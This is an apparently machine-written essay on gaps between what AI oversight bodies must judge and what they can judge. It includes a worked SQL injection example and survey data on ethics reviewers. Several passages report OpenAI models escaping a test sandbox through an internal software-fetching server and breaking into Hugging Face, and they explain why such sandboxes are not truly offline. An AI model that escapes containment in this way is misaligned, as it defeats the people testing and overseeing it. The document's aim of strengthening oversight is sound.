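# Expertise gaps in AI oversight: when reviewers cannot judge security risk

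## Who oversees AI systems and what they are asked to judge

Oversight of AI systems is the work of approving, testing, questioning and investigating AI systems that others have built. Reviewers work in companies, universities, government agencies and outside testing firms, and many trained in ethics, law or policy. Some of what they must judge is technical, such as whether an AI agent (a model that takes actions with software tools over many steps) could escape a company's test environment. The expertise gap is the difference between what reviewers must judge and what they can judge.

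### The reviewers

An ethics committee decides whether researchers may begin a study on human subjects. In the United States, such a committee is usually called an institutional review board (IRB). Its members review AI projects that involve people, such as patients whose records train a model or students who try out a tutoring chatbot.

A company safety board decides whether a finished model may be released to the public. Fortune (2025) described OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee as a four-person panel led by the Carnegie Mellon professor Zico Kolter, with the authority to halt a release it finds unsafe. When OpenAI announced the line-up in 2024, the other members were a co-founder of the question-and-answer site Quora, a retired US Army general and a former general counsel of Sony. Company leadership briefs the committee on the safety evaluations of a major model, and the committee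 can delay the launch until the company addresses its concerns. In September 2026 the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls the company, added Paul Christiano, who has spent years researching how to make AI systems pursue what people intend. The board's chair cited Christiano's technical judgment as one reason for the appointment, and in *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) hoped to "help provide expertise".

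Regulators set conditions that a product must meet before anyone may sell or use it, and punish breaches afterwards. New York City's Local Law 144, for example, forbids employers from using automated hiring tools that have not been audited for bias. The law came up repeatedly at the workshop behind the National Academies' *Evaluation, Testing, and Oversight* (2025), where Daniel Ho of Stanford also said that US federal agencies often lack the capacity to conduct audits themselves.

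Auditors check a company's safety and security claims against evidence the public cannot see, either on a schedule or in response to events such as a new release or a serious incident. For the most advanced models, this is still partly a plan. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) concluded in *Frontier AI Auditing* that auditing in their full sense of the term did not exist as of December 2025. However, they counted a review by the testing organisation METR of a risk report from the AI company Anthropic among the first audits at the lowest of their four levels of assurance.

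Outside evaluators test the model itself, mostly before release, and report what it can do or tends to do, but the company decides whether to release it. According to Brundage and colleagues, most evaluators get no more access than an ordinary user, though a few government institutes have had more.

Engineers who review code decide whether a colleague's change may go into a working system, usually before anyone uses the change. They are more likely than other people who oversee AI systems to see the relevant line of code.

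People who oversee AI systems are asked to judge a very wide range of issues. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to cover criminal misuse, unintended behaviour by the model, theft of the model or of customers' data, and harms such as emotional dependence on a chatbot. Kolter described the panel's remit as "the entire swath of safety and security issues". Nobody is an expert in all of these. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy & Technology told the National Academies workshop that decision makers usually have to act quickly and cannot develop deep expertise in every aspect of what they are evaluating. A "non-specialist" is therefore anyone, however senior, who lacks working skill in the field that a particular judgment calls for, including a security engineer who has to judge a question about informed consent.

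### A vulnerability, worked through

A security vulnerability is a weakness in a system that lets someone, or an AI agent, do what the system's owner meant to prevent. Official definitions are similar. NIST's *vulnerability*, the US standards agency's glossary entry, also covers weaknesses in procedures and internal controls. CERT/CC's *Vulnerability*, from a US centre that coordinates the handling of such flaws, defines it as conditions that allow someone to violate an explicit or implicit security policy. The cause may be a software defect, a configuration, a design decision or an unexpected interaction between two systems. A system can therefore be vulnerable even when all its code does what the programmer intended, and a reviewer has to know what the owner wanted to prevent to recognise this.

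A web form makes a good example. Suppose a website looks people up in a database when they log in. Many databases take their commands in a language called SQL. The programmer has written most of a command in advance, and the program pastes in whatever the visitor types, between two quotation marks. If the visitor types `maria`, the database receives this:

```
SELECT * FROM users WHERE username = 'maria'
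```

In English: fetch every row in the table of users where the name is maria. One row comes back. Now another visitor types `' OR '1'='1`, the string that serves as the example in IEEE's *SQL Injection*. The program pastes it in just as before, and the database receives this:

```
SELECT * FROM users WHERE username = '' OR '1'='1'
```

The visitor's first quotation mark ends the name early, so the database treats everything after it as part of the command. The command now selects rows where the name is empty or where 1 equals 1. Since 1 always equals 1, it returns every row. If the site logs in anyone it finds a row for, it lets in an unauthorized visitor. An attacker can use the same trick to list, read and change the database's tables.

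According to OWASP's *SQL Injection*, a guide from a web security nonprofit, the flaw occurs when data enters a program from an untrusted source and the program uses that data to build a query. Neither condition is alarming by itself, since nearly every website accepts text from strangers and many programs build queries as they run. MITRE's *CWE-89*, the entry for this flaw in a standard catalogue of software weaknesses, explains that when the two are combined, the database can interpret a visitor's text as SQL rather than as ordinary data.

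The fix for SQL injection is small. The *Secure by Design Alert* (2024) from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and the FBI told developers to use parameterized queries, in which the program sends the database a command with a blank in it and sends the visitor's text separately. If a visitor enters `' OR '1'='1` as a username, the database searches for a user with that exact name and finds no match.

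Developers have had this advice for a long time. CISA issued the alert after attackers used a SQL injection flaw in a file-transfer product, affecting thousands of organisations, and noted that the problem had been widely known for two decades. CISA and the FBI blamed inattention, writing that developers "fail to treat user-supplied content as potentially malicious", as quoted in ITPro's *FBI and CISA say it's time to delete SQL injection flaws*. CodePath's *SQL Injection* reports that injection flaws as a class ranked first in OWASP's list of top web risks in 2013 and 2017, third in 2021 and fifth in 2025, though the fall may just mean that other problems grew. Professionals still make this mistake, so it would be odd to think less of a lawyer on an ethics committee for missing it.

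### One project, two reviewers

For example, a university team studying how people with depression talk to a counselling chatbot might have volunteers log in through a form like the one above. The database behind it would hold their conversations.

An ethics reviewer asks hard questions that a scan of the code cannot answer, such as who the volunteers are, whether they will understand what they are agreeing to, and how the team will document their consent. The federal approval criteria published by the Social Security Administration require equitable selection of subjects and require boards to be alert to people whom others could pressure, such as children, prisoners and people with impaired decision-making capacity. The list in the University of Nevada, Reno's *DHHS Regulations* adds that, where appropriate, the research plan must provide for monitoring the data to keep subjects safe, and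 for protecting their privacy and the confidentiality of what they disclose. A reviewer who knows something about AI would probably also ask whether the chatbot serves some groups worse than others, and who gets hurt when it gives bad advice.

A security specialist would want different documents, ones that show which inputs the program trusts and who can type into them. The specialist would also want to know whether the login page uses a database account that can only look up names or one that can also delete tables, whether the conversations are in the same database as the usernames, and what else someone who took over the web server could reach.

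The ethics committee is required to consider confidentiality, so the flaw in the login page is clearly within its remit. The team's application probably says that the conversations will be kept in a password-protected database. That is true, but the password gives very little protection because of one line of code, which nobody sent to the committee and most of its members could not have read. The federal criteria deliberately exclude some other risks from review. They tell boards to set aside the long-range effects of applying a study's findings so, on a plain reading, a member could not take into account what companies might later do with a more persuasive chatbot.

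The same thing can happen when there is no code to review. A team might write in its test plan that an AI agent will run in an offline sandbox, a closed computing environment separate from real systems, and that the agent can install software through a server inside the company. That server needs internet access to fetch the software, so an agent that can make it fetch something else is not offline. OpenAI's models got out by such a route and broke into the AI platform Hugging Face (OpenAI, 2026).

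### Three parts of the gap

Reviewers can misjudge the login page or the sandbox in three ways, and each calls for a different remedy.

Reviewers may not know to look for security risks. The committee never asks what happens to the text that volunteers type, and the reader of the test plan sees the word "offline" and asks nothing further. Measurement habits make this worse. Bogen argued at the workshop that the choice of what to measure shapes what counts as a risk. A standard question on a form might help a lot. Anyone can ask "What can the sandbox connect to, including inside the company?", although understanding the answer takes some skill.

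Reviewers may look at the flaw and not recognise it. The vulnerable query works for Maria and everybody else with an ordinary name, so trying out the page reveals nothing. A checklist helps much less with this part of the gap, because somebody has to imagine a visitor who types a quotation mark on purpose. Penetration testers, whom companies hire to attack their own systems, think this way. Brundage and colleagues describe them as searching creatively for unexpected failures and chaining subtle weaknesses together, and contrast this with checking whether a company meets its documented requirements.

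Reviewers may also know about a flaw but be unable to rate its seriousness. Suppose a scanning tool has flagged a study's login page for SQL injection. Whether the committee should stop the study depends on whether the database holds forty dummy accounts or the conversations of four hundred depressed people, whether the page faces the open internet, and what its database account can do. Hanna Wallach of Microsoft Research described to the workshop how risks can be ranked by multiplying how undesirable an event is by how probable it is. For the login page, a security specialist is better placed to estimate the probability, but the ethics reviewer may well be the better judge of how bad exposure would be for these volunteers, so neither can do the multiplication alone. Technical staff misjudge seriousness too. OpenAI acknowledged in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) that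 a team had seen early signs weeks before the break-in, and that their wider implications went unrecognised when testing resumed.

### The reverse gap

A security specialist who reviews the chatbot study without other reviewers will make sure the login page uses a parameterized query, but may then approve a study in which a lecturer recruits students whom the lecturer also grades, or a consent form that doesn't say who will keep the conversations. Neither problem is a vulnerability, because the software works as its owner intends and the harm comes from something the owner never meant to prevent.

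Reviewers can also do good technical work on a badly chosen question. Alex Givens of the Center for Democracy & Technology recalled that when advocates asked why the audits under Local Law 144 covered race, ethnicity and sex but not disability, they were told that disability discrimination would be too hard to measure. An auditor could correctly do every calculation the law asks for and have nothing to report about disabled applicants. Laura Weidinger of Google DeepMind warned the same workshop against favouring risks that are easier to measure, and gave the addictive properties of chatbots as an example of something that is hard to measure but important to.

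*In-House Evaluation is Not Enough* (Longpre, 2025) makes a related argument about AI companies' own testers. Longpre, a doctoral student at MIT, thinks highly of these teams but doubts that they can find every kind of flaw in systems that, by his group's estimate, reached about a billion people. The teams probably lack a fluent speaker of each language their users speak, and some flaws can only be found with the knowledge of outside experts such as lawyers and doctors. Outsiders who find flaws in AI systems also get less support than those who find conventional security flaws. Someone who finds a database flaw in a major product often has legal protection, a platform for reporting it and perhaps a reward; Google alone had paid out $12 million in a year. In the spring of 2025, someone who found that a chatbot was producing harmful material had almost none of this, apart from some early bounty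 schemes at companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic.

Workshop remarks and an invented login page are enough to establish that the gap exists in both directions, but not how large it is among the people who sit on these bodies. It is also unclear whether the gap closes when an AI model finds, explains, criticises or summarises material for a human to judge, and how an institution can bring together the right people to investigate once something has gone wrong. Brundage and colleagues suggest that an auditing organisation without enough expertise should subcontract or join a consortium. That is sensible, but it assumes that someone there already knows which expertise is missing.

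## Theory: when a non-specialist can check specialist work

Reviewers who need outside expertise have to choose experts whose work they cannot judge. Socrates raises this problem in Plato's *Charmides* when he wonders whether a man can tell a real doctor from someone who only pretends to be one. In *Experts*, the philosopher Alvin Goldman (2001) framed it in a way that a number of later philosophers took up. A novice hears two self-described experts contradict each other. The novice has no opinion on the subject, or too little confidence in it to break the tie, and cannot become an expert before having to decide. Goldman asks whether the novice can still have good reason to believe one of them over the other.

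### Two specialists and a login page

Suppose the ethics committee reviewing the counselling chatbot study has hired a penetration tester, who reports that the login page is open to SQL injection. The developer who built the page disagrees, because the program puts a backslash before every quotation mark a visitor types, which tells the database to treat the mark as ordinary text. The tester answers that with some character sets the database reads the backslash as part of another character, and so doesn't treat the quotation mark as ordinary text. The committee's chair, a law professor, has to decide whether the study can start on Monday.

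Goldman lists five kinds of evidence that someone in the chair's position can use to judge the two experts: the arguments they give, whether other experts agree with them, how other experts rate them (including their credentials), their interests, and their track records.

The chair can't judge much from the arguments themselves, because most of the statements in them are what Goldman calls esoteric, meaning that a novice can't know whether they are true. But the chair can watch how the exchange goes. If the tester rebuts each of the developer's points and the developer never rebuts the tester's, Goldman would count that as a sign, though not a conclusive one, that the tester knows more. He is warier of speed and polish, which coached witnesses also have. In a security dispute, even rebuttals seem like weak evidence, because a tester can always raise another exotic attack, and the developer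 of a safe page may run out of answers first.

So the chair asks three more engineers, and all three side with the developer. Whether this should count depends on how they came to agree. Goldman compares the followers of a guru, who believe whatever the guru believes and so add nothing to the guru's word. He shows with probability theory that a second opinion is evidence only if

```
P(second expert agrees | first expert is right)  >  P(second expert agrees | first expert is wrong)
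```

If the three engineers learned the backslash trick from the same tutorial as the developer, they would side with the developer whether or not the page is safe. The two probabilities are then equal, so the three extra votes add no evidence. Nor does the vote of an engineer who would back the developer only 40% of the time, but equally often whether the page is safe or not. Coady objects in *When experts disagree* that this principle is not true in general and that Goldman's proof relies on an illegitimate assumption. The principle looks too strict in at least one kind of case. If ten companies each tried several code scanners and settled on the same one, their choice is some evidence for the scanner, even though the ten copies will make identical mistakes from then on.

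Goldman treats credentials as another form of agreement, since established experts award them to people who have mastered what those experts consider basic. A certificate in penetration testing would be some evidence of expertise here, and a doctorate in computer science perhaps surprisingly little, but the chair would need some knowledge of the field to recognise that. The chair can more easily find out about the experts' interests. Goldman cites a 1999 comparison of studies of new cancer drugs, in which 38% of nonprofit-funded studies reached unfavourable conclusions, against 5% of those funded by drug companies. The developer wants the page to go live, and the tester may earn a bonus for every flaw. The chair should probably trust both a little less, but that doesn't settle which of them to believe.

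Goldman thinks track records may be the best evidence. Even a novice who can't tell right answers from wrong ones at first can sometimes judge a track record, because some esoteric statements later become easy to check. Few people today could say whether there will be an eclipse over Santa Fe on a given day in 2130, but anyone there that day will know. The chair can ask how many of the tester's earlier reports led the owners to fix something. The developer's record is much harder to judge, because ten years without a known break-in may only mean that nobody attacked the developer's pages, or that nobody noticed a break-in.

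### What a demonstration proves

The tester can win the argument faster by logging in to the study as somebody else while the committee watches. Finding the right string of characters may have taken a week, but the chair can see in a minute that it works.

Wei's *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* collects tasks like this, which are much easier to verify than to solve. Examples include solving a sudoku and building a website like Instagram, which takes a team of engineers years to write but can quickly be checked to see if it works properly. That check doesn't show whether the site is secure, since the login page worked properly for Maria even though it was vulnerable.

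A tester can show that a web page has a flaw by typing the input that triggers it. Showing that the page has no flaw would mean ruling out every input anyone might ever type, including ones nobody has thought of yet. *Unfalsifiability of security claims* (Herley, 2016) makes the general point that people can observe that a system is insecure, but no observation shows that it is secure, because security concerns what will happen at some unspecified time in the future. Herley, a researcher at Microsoft, had used a six-character lowercase password at a major online retailer for fifteen years without incident, which doesn't show whether the password is safe or unsafe.

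Mathematical proof gives non-specialists only limited help in checking security. Böhme (2024), in *Guarantees in Software Security*, describes how researchers proved that seL4, the core of an operating system, let information flow through storage only where the security policy allowed. Five years later, other researchers discovered Spectre, a processor weakness that broke the proven property. The proof had missed it because it described only the program and left out the processor. A non-specialist could hardly have spotted this omission by reading the proof, since even Benjamin Pierce, a leading researcher in the field, needed a full week to prepare two lectures on another seL4 proof.

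A clean result from a tool doesn't prove that no flaw exists, but if the tool is known to catch most flaws of a certain kind, it makes a flaw of that kind less likely. Böhme's claim that a tool's failure to detect flaws "has absolutely no bearing" on whether one exists is therefore right as a point of logic but too strong as a rule for weighing evidence. However, people can measure a tool's catch rate only on kinds of flaw they already know about.

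Herley argues that new attacks can add items to a list of required safeguards, but no observation can remove one. Suppose a specialist insists that any study without a certain safeguard is insecure. Refuting this would require an example of a secure study without the safeguard, and nobody can observe that a study is secure. A committee that defers to security specialists because it cannot weigh the assumptions behind each item will therefore end up with a long list and no way to rank it.

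Demonstrations can also mislead people who don't know what to look for. In 1984 Britain's Central Electricity Generating Board crashed a speeding train into a flask for spent nuclear fuel, in front of spectators and television cameras. The flask survived, and the board's chairman said of the public, "If they're not convinced by this they won't be convinced by anything." *The Third Wave of Science Studies* (Collins and Evans, 2002) reports that other experts noticed that the rails beyond the point of impact, which could have pierced the flask, were missing. The wagon's wheels, which could have dug into the ground and made the impact worse, were also missing.

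Later that year, American agencies crashed an airliner to test a fuel meant to reduce fires. The plane burst into flames, and newspapers called the fuel a failure. The experts said the crash was harsher than planned and some passengers could have escaped. The same caution applies to the tester's login. It proves that the page on the screen has a flaw, but somebody still has to check whether that page has the same settings as the real one and what an intruder could reach from it.

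### Doing security and talking about it

To ask those questions, a reviewer needs what Collins and Evans call interactional expertise, the ability to discuss a field competently with its specialists without necessarily being able to do their work. They distinguish this from contributory expertise, the ability to do the work itself, such as finding vulnerabilities or writing code that resists attack.

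Collins coined the term "interactional expertise" while studying physicists trying to detect gravitational waves, though the idea goes back to earlier debates about artificial intelligence and the sociology of knowledge. *Expertise Revisited I* (Collins and Evans, 2015) reprints part of an argument Collins had in 2000 with Barry Barish, the director of the LIGO detector project. Barish held that a 40-metre prototype had already reduced noise to the required level, so the 4-kilometre detectors needed only their extra length. Collins asked whether the prototype had been running with "power recycling", a configuration the large detectors would need. It had not, and Barish agreed that the new configuration could add noise, though only of a kind he considered boring and technical.

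An oversight body needs at least one member who can question specialists about their work, even if that member could not do the work. A test plan for an AI agent might report that the agent failed to escape from a sandbox, and someone has to ask whether the sandbox had the same network connections during the test as it will have in the real run. Collins and Evans think peer review and the assessment of grant applications would be impossible without this kind of knowledge, which they call interactional expertise. The body can hire a penetration tester if no member has contributory expertise, the ability to do the work, but it still needs a member who can tell the tester what to look at and understand the answer.

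Collins and Evans argue in their earlier paper that two groups can combine their knowledge as long as one of them speaks the other's language. The person who speaks both languages could equally be a security engineer who has spent years among research ethicists or an ethicist who has spent years among security engineers.

Interactional expertise does seem to take years to acquire. Collins had spent nearly a decade among the physicists when he passed a test in which judges compared his answers with a physicist's, and the organisers had banned mathematical questions. He and Evans warn against an "interactional expertise lite" that people could claim without such immersion. One of their checks is whether a person knows, without being told, which publications the specialists take seriously. They also remark, about Collins's own book, that a clear explanation of a science makes readers feel they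 understand it when they don't. This applies at least as well to an AI model that explains a vulnerability in fluent, friendly prose.

*Developing a theoretical scaffolding for interactional competence* proposes that people who work alongside scientists aim to know enough to ask questions that prompt ethical and societal reflection during the work. This is a more modest aim than spending a decade with security engineers, which most ethics reviewers will never do.

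Collins did not think that his fluency, which he had shown in his performance against Barish, gave him any right to decide whether the detectors would work, because Barish had to take responsibility for that. He and Evans also separate the technical part of a decision from the political part, so a security specialist has no special authority over how much risk of a leak the committee may impose on depressed volunteers.

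### Scalable oversight and sandwiching

Because fluency takes so long to acquire, AI assistance that could substitute for it would be very useful. Researchers in scalable oversight study how people can supervise AI systems whose work they cannot check unaided. They first need a way to tell whether the supervision succeeded, which is impossible if nobody can check the work.

*Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) adopted a way around this called sandwiching, which Ajeya Cotra had proposed the year before. Researchers choose a task on which a model is more capable than typical people but less capable than specialists, and the name refers to the model's place between the two groups. Non-specialists then try to get reliable work out of the model. They may question it, ask it the same thing several times or set two copies to debate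 each other, but they may not use any help from specialists, including anything specialists have already written. When the non-specialists are satisfied, specialists judge how well they did. In the paper's example, people without medical training try to get sound medical advice from a language model, and clinicians assess the result.

If the method falls short, the researchers change it and run the whole cycle again. They hope to find a method that works the first time, without specialists to check the result at the end, because people will have no such check when a model surpasses every specialist.

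Researchers can score AI assistance by how much of the gap between non-specialists and specialists it closes. If non-specialists judge 50% of cases correctly alone and 70% with assistance, while specialists manage 90%, the assistance has closed half the gap. But researchers also need the model's own score. If the model gets 75% by itself, adding the non-specialists lowers accuracy, and an institution that wanted accuracy would do better to use the model alone. Bowman and colleagues included this comparison, and their assisted participants beat the model. In *Confirmation bias* (2025), more elaborate methods of assistance did no better than letting people consult a good model.

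Researchers often simplify the design. Bowman and colleagues let participants chat with the model but not retrain it, and used exam questions with known answers instead of a panel of specialists. They also excluded one participant per task who had outscored the model unaided, because the design requires non-specialists who know less about the subject than the model does. *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight* (2026) brings the design closer to software work. Its users lack the development skills to say exactly what they want or check what they get, and an expert judges only the final document.

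Sandwiching is difficult to apply to security because the specialists who check the results at the end do not have a complete list of the flaws. They can confirm a flaw that someone has found, but they cannot certify that the remaining code has none. Experimenters can get around this by planting flaws themselves, but they then learn only how well people find the kinds of flaws that experimenters think to plant.

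### Two hundred changes, ten flaws

A small calculation shows what a reviewer adds to an AI tool. Suppose a team makes 200 changes to its code, and 10 of them contain a security flaw. The tool flags 8 of the 10 flawed changes and 19 of the 190 sound ones, so 8 of its 27 flags, or about 30%, are real. A reviewer then decides which flags to keep, and the team fixes those changes.

| Who sorts the 27 flags | Real flags kept | False flags kept | Flaws left in the code |
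|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody: the team acts on all of them | 8 | 19 | 2 |
| A specialist who is right 90% of the time | 7.2 | 1.9 | 2.8 |
| A reviewer who guesses | 4 | 9.5 | 6 |

The specialist removes nearly all the false alarms but also dismisses about one real flaw. The guesser dismisses half of the real flags and half of the false alarms, so the share of real flags stays at 30%, and six flaws remain in the code instead of the two that would remain with no reviewer. For security, a guessing reviewer is worse than none. The only benefit is that the team wastes less time on false alarms, and discarding half the flags at random would have the same effect.

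In general, let `p` be the share of changes with a flaw, `s` the share of flawed changes that the tool flags, and `f` the share of sound changes that it flags. Let `a` be the chance that the reviewer keeps a real flag and `e` the chance that the reviewer keeps a false one. Then, among the flags the reviewer keeps:

```
real : false  =  p/(1 − p)  ×  s/f  ×  a/e
```

For the specialist, this is 10/190 × 0.8/0.1 × 0.9/0.1, or about 3.8 real flags for every false one, so 79% are real. For the guesser, `a/e` is 1, so the review doesn't change the ratio. This is another case of Goldman's condition that a second opinion on a flag is useful only if the reviewer is more likely to approve the flag when it is right than when it is wrong. A reviewer who approves every flag also has an `a/e` of 1, but keeps all 8 real flags.

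Suppose the tool improves and raises only a tenth as many false alarms. It then produces about 10 flags, 8 of them real, and a non-specialist who passes them all on does slightly better than the specialist did with the old tool. A specialist who is still right 90% of the time would remove fewer than two false alarms and lose almost one real flaw. That would do more harm than good when a false alarm wastes an hour and a flaw exposes the volunteers' conversations. If the tool instead catches all 10 flaws but raises as many false alarms as before, 34% of its flags are real. The specialist keeps 9 of the real ones and the guesser keeps 5, so a reviewer's skill still matters a great deal.

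The original tool leaves 173 changes unflagged, and 2 of them are flawed. That is about 1.2%, compared with 5% of all changes, so an unflagged change is less likely to be flawed. But sorting the flags, however skillfully, cannot find those two flaws. Somebody has to read the unflagged changes, which is more than six times as much reading as sorting the flags. If the specialist misses 10% of flaws regardless of what the tool missed, this reading leaves 0.2 flaws on average, but the specialist will also object to about 17 sound changes.

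That assumes the specialist and the tool miss different things. They may not, if the tool learned from the same catalogues of known flaws as the specialist did. The number of flaws that both miss is

```
number of changes  ×  p  ×  (1 − s)  ×  m
```

where `m` is the chance that the reviewer misses a flaw given that the tool has missed it. When `m` is 0.1, 0.2 flaws get past both. At 0.5 it is one flaw, and at 1 it is both, and the specialist has read 173 changes for nothing. A specialist's score on ordinary flaws says little about `m`, because the flaws that matter here are the ones the tool found hard.

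A non-specialist who understands the code only through the tool's explanations has an `m` close to 1, and will tend to accept its false alarms along with its real flags. Goldman says a second opinion can be partly independent if the second person reaches the conclusion by a separate route, or goes through the first person's reasons and considers objections that the first person didn't. Raising objections to a security argument takes a specialist, or at least someone fluent, but other reviewers may be able to use a separate route. For example, the team could require the tool to attach a working demonstration to each flag. If the tool managed this for 6 of the 8 real flags and none of the false ones, a reviewer who could only watch the demonstrations would keep 6 real flags and no false ones, while the guesser would keep 4 real flags and 9 or 10 false ones. The two flaws that the tool never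 flagged would still be in the code.

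## Surveys and membership records: what skills oversight bodies have

Researchers surveyed ethics committee members about what they felt able to judge and what training they wanted. The surveys do not contain the numbers needed for such a calculation, like the share of real flaws a reviewer recognises. Judging by their announcements, companies have not surveyed their own oversight bodies this way, but they publish members' names and careers, so anyone can count how many have worked in security or machine learning.

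### What committee members report

In May 2021 the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organisation, held workshops with 42 people from public and private AI research institutions. It also interviewed eight experts. Its *Looking before we leap* (2022) lists six problems with ethics review of AI research. The first is that many committees lack the resources, expertise and training to deal with the risks. Members are often unpaid volunteers who may not have time to review a whole application properly. Companies' committees tended to have more money, but many kept their processes secret and used strict non-disclosure agreements to control how outside experts took part.

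The first large survey of what committee members want to learn came a little later. *Knowledge needs of research ethics committees for the integration of ethics* (Stahl, Aucouturier and colleagues, 2025) reports 261 responses from across Europe, collected between 14 November and 31 December 2022. ChatGPT came out two weeks after the survey opened. Respondents could select more than one role; 147 were committee members, 111 were senior researchers and only 8 came from industry. The researchers had expected mostly doctors and biomedical scientists, and were surprised that 130 respondents had a background in the social sciences, humanities or arts, slightly more than the 122 from medicine and health.

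The respondents rated the need for ethics training on each of a list of technologies from 1 to 5. They rated AI high and familiar technologies, such as cloud computing and the internet, lower. This is a problem for security because familiar technologies can also create risks. The flaw in the counselling study's login page is in an ordinary web form, and OpenAI's models got out of their sandbox through an ordinary server for fetching software. A committee trained on AI but not on web technology would still miss the flaw in the login page.

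The survey also asked how detailed the training should be. Of the 220 people who answered, 111 wanted it to cover a technology in a broad area, such as AI in healthcare. Only 23 wanted a more specific technology, such as machine learning, and nobody chose a specific application, such as facial recognition for the police. Stahl and colleagues suggest that the ethical issues may be fairly generic, so committees don't need detailed expertise in every new technology. That seems right for consent, and mostly right for privacy as a principle. It is wrong for vulnerabilities, because the safety of a login page can depend on a single line of code. The respondents' choice may still have been sensible, since nobody can train in everything and a committee can call in a specialist if it knows that it needs one.

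A second European survey, reported in *Ethical Challenges of New Technologies and Insights from Research Ethics Experts* (Lukaševičienė, Aliukonis and colleagues, 2026), covered competence more directly. It received 187 responses between February and April 2024, 108 of them from committee members. Half of all respondents had more than six years' experience of ethics assessment. The most common backgrounds were biomedicine and health (32%), social sciences (22%) and life sciences (17%).

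When asked what hinders the review of AI research in health, 59% of respondents chose a lack of scientific or technical understanding, the most common answer. Respondents also chose a lack of specific guidelines (46%) and a lack of ethics expertise (44%), even though ethics is the reviewers' own field. Only 41% thought current oversight of such research was sufficient, compared with 69% for biobanks, which store human tissue and data and have been familiar to committees for decades.

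Respondents felt much surer about some parts of the job than others. When reviewing AI research in health, 72% felt competent to judge consent and around 60% to judge data protection and privacy, while 21% felt incompetent to judge bias. On the survey's closest question to security, which concerned cybercrime in extended reality (virtual and augmented reality), 35% felt competent and 42% felt incompetent. Those percentages come from about 43 people, so the two groups differ by only three people, and the result is not a reliable measure of how many European reviewers understand security.

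The data protection figure doesn't necessarily show that reviewers can judge security. Lukaševičienė and colleagues think reviewers are confident because they know the GDPR, the EU's data protection law. Knowing that law well helps a reviewer tell whether a team has a lawful reason to store the volunteers' conversations and how long it may keep them, but it doesn't help the reviewer notice a flaw that lets a stranger read those conversations by typing a quotation mark.

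Lukaševičienė and colleagues also describe confusion about who should check the data. Most research institutions now have a data protection officer, so some committees may assume that someone else is checking, while others review the data in depth without the expertise. In many places, it is just as unclear whether security falls within a committee's remit. In the counselling study, the committee could leave the database to the data protection officer, who could check the consent form and retention period but leave the code to the developer.

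Although technical understanding was the biggest obstacle for AI, only 57% of respondents chose the technology's scientific aspects when asked what training would be most useful, while 85% chose the ethics assessment of technology. Perhaps reviewers want to get better at their own job and would rather rely on others for technical knowledge. That would be a reasonable division of labour, as long as somebody on the committee can recognise when it needs outside help.

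In Canada, the complaints were mainly about rules. Cappello et al. surveyed the chairs and vice-chairs of ethics boards at public universities, along with the managers of research ethics offices. The answers confirmed the researchers' suspicion that boards were struggling to apply the national policy on research with humans to AI. The researchers think a lack of guidance from the bodies responsible for the policy is probably making this worse. Adding a security engineer to a board would not solve this problem, because the engineer would not know any better what the policy requires.

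Training for committees has begun on a modest scale. In *Training Bioethics Professionals in AI Ethics*, Aucouturier and Grinbaum (2025) describe a three-hour session they ran in France and South Africa. Participants hear a presentation for an hour, review invented projects in groups for an hour, and then compare results. They have a glossary of twelve terms and a checklist with eight chapters, one of which covers cybersecurity and biosecurity.

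One of the invented projects, an AI coaching system meant to prevent relapses of major depression, is close to the counselling study. Aucouturier and Grinbaum report that the main concerns about it are harm to patients and loss of autonomy, followed by human oversight and, last, data privacy. Cybersecurity is not among them, although the checklist has a chapter on it. It is a secondary concern in an exercise on breast cancer diagnosis, where a malicious participant might corrupt the model with bad data. This is weak evidence, because participants had to pick out the most serious concerns and the coaching project may have had few security problems. Still, every participant had the question in the checklist, which is probably the most that three hours can do for someone who has never looked for a vulnerability.

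### What self-reported need can show

None of these studies measured performance, such as whether respondents could find a flaw in an application. Lukaševičienė and colleagues warn that people's ratings of their own competence may not match their expertise, and that people interested in new technology may have been more likely to respond. Stahl and colleagues could not calculate a response rate because the invitation went out through mailing lists and social media.

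The two European surveys are also less independent than they appear. Both came out of irecs, an EU-funded project that develops training for ethics committees, and both were sent through some of the same professional networks, so some people probably answered both. The project had an obvious reason to ask about training needs, and asking how much training is needed invites high ratings. A respondent could rate the need for AI training 5 out of 5 because they thought other committees needed it.

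The surveys show fairly well the part of the gap that reviewers are aware of. If 59% of the people who review AI research in health report that a lack of technical understanding hinders their work, it very likely does, and institutions can act on that without waiting for a better study. They could start by paying specialists to join a review when a committee asks for their help.

The surveys are much worse at showing gaps that reviewers don't know they have. A reviewer who sees the word "offline" in a test plan and moves on doesn't notice a lack of technical understanding, so won't report one. The true gap in security expertise could therefore be larger than the reported one. It could also be smaller, because a reviewer who has read a lot about machine learning may feel less competent than a colleague who has read nothing, and members of an overworked committee lose nothing by asking for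 more training. The survey answers alone don't show which error is bigger.

Researchers could test reviewers' skill directly with fairly few resources. They could plant a few security flaws in mock applications like those in the training session, count how many each reviewer finds, and compare the reviewers who felt competent in data protection with those who didn't. If both groups found equally few flaws, a chair would know not to assign applications on the basis of members' confidence. The test would be clearly better than asking reviewers how competent they feel, though it would have the usual weakness of planted flaws.

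### Who sits on the companies' bodies

The count below covers two company bodies. Members count towards machine learning if they have done research in it, and towards security if they have worked in computer security or led an organisation that works in it. National security policy does not count as computer security.

| Body and date of count | Members | Machine learning | Security | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
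| OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, September 2024 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, September 2026 | 5 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, October 2026 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 4 |

OpenAI's committee has become more technical since it began. OpenAI (2024) announced in May that four directors, including chief executive Sam Altman, would lead it. None of the four was a machine learning researcher or a security specialist. Paul Nakasone, a retired general, joined in June. According to heise online's *OpenAI founds independent body*, by September the committee consisted of Zico Kolter as its head, Nakasone, Adam D'Angelo and Nicole Seligman. Altman was no longer on it. The count puts D'Angelo under "neither", which is perhaps harsh because he had been Facebook's chief technology officer and so knows how people build software. The 2026 row adds Paul Christiano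 to these four, on the assumption that they have all stayed.

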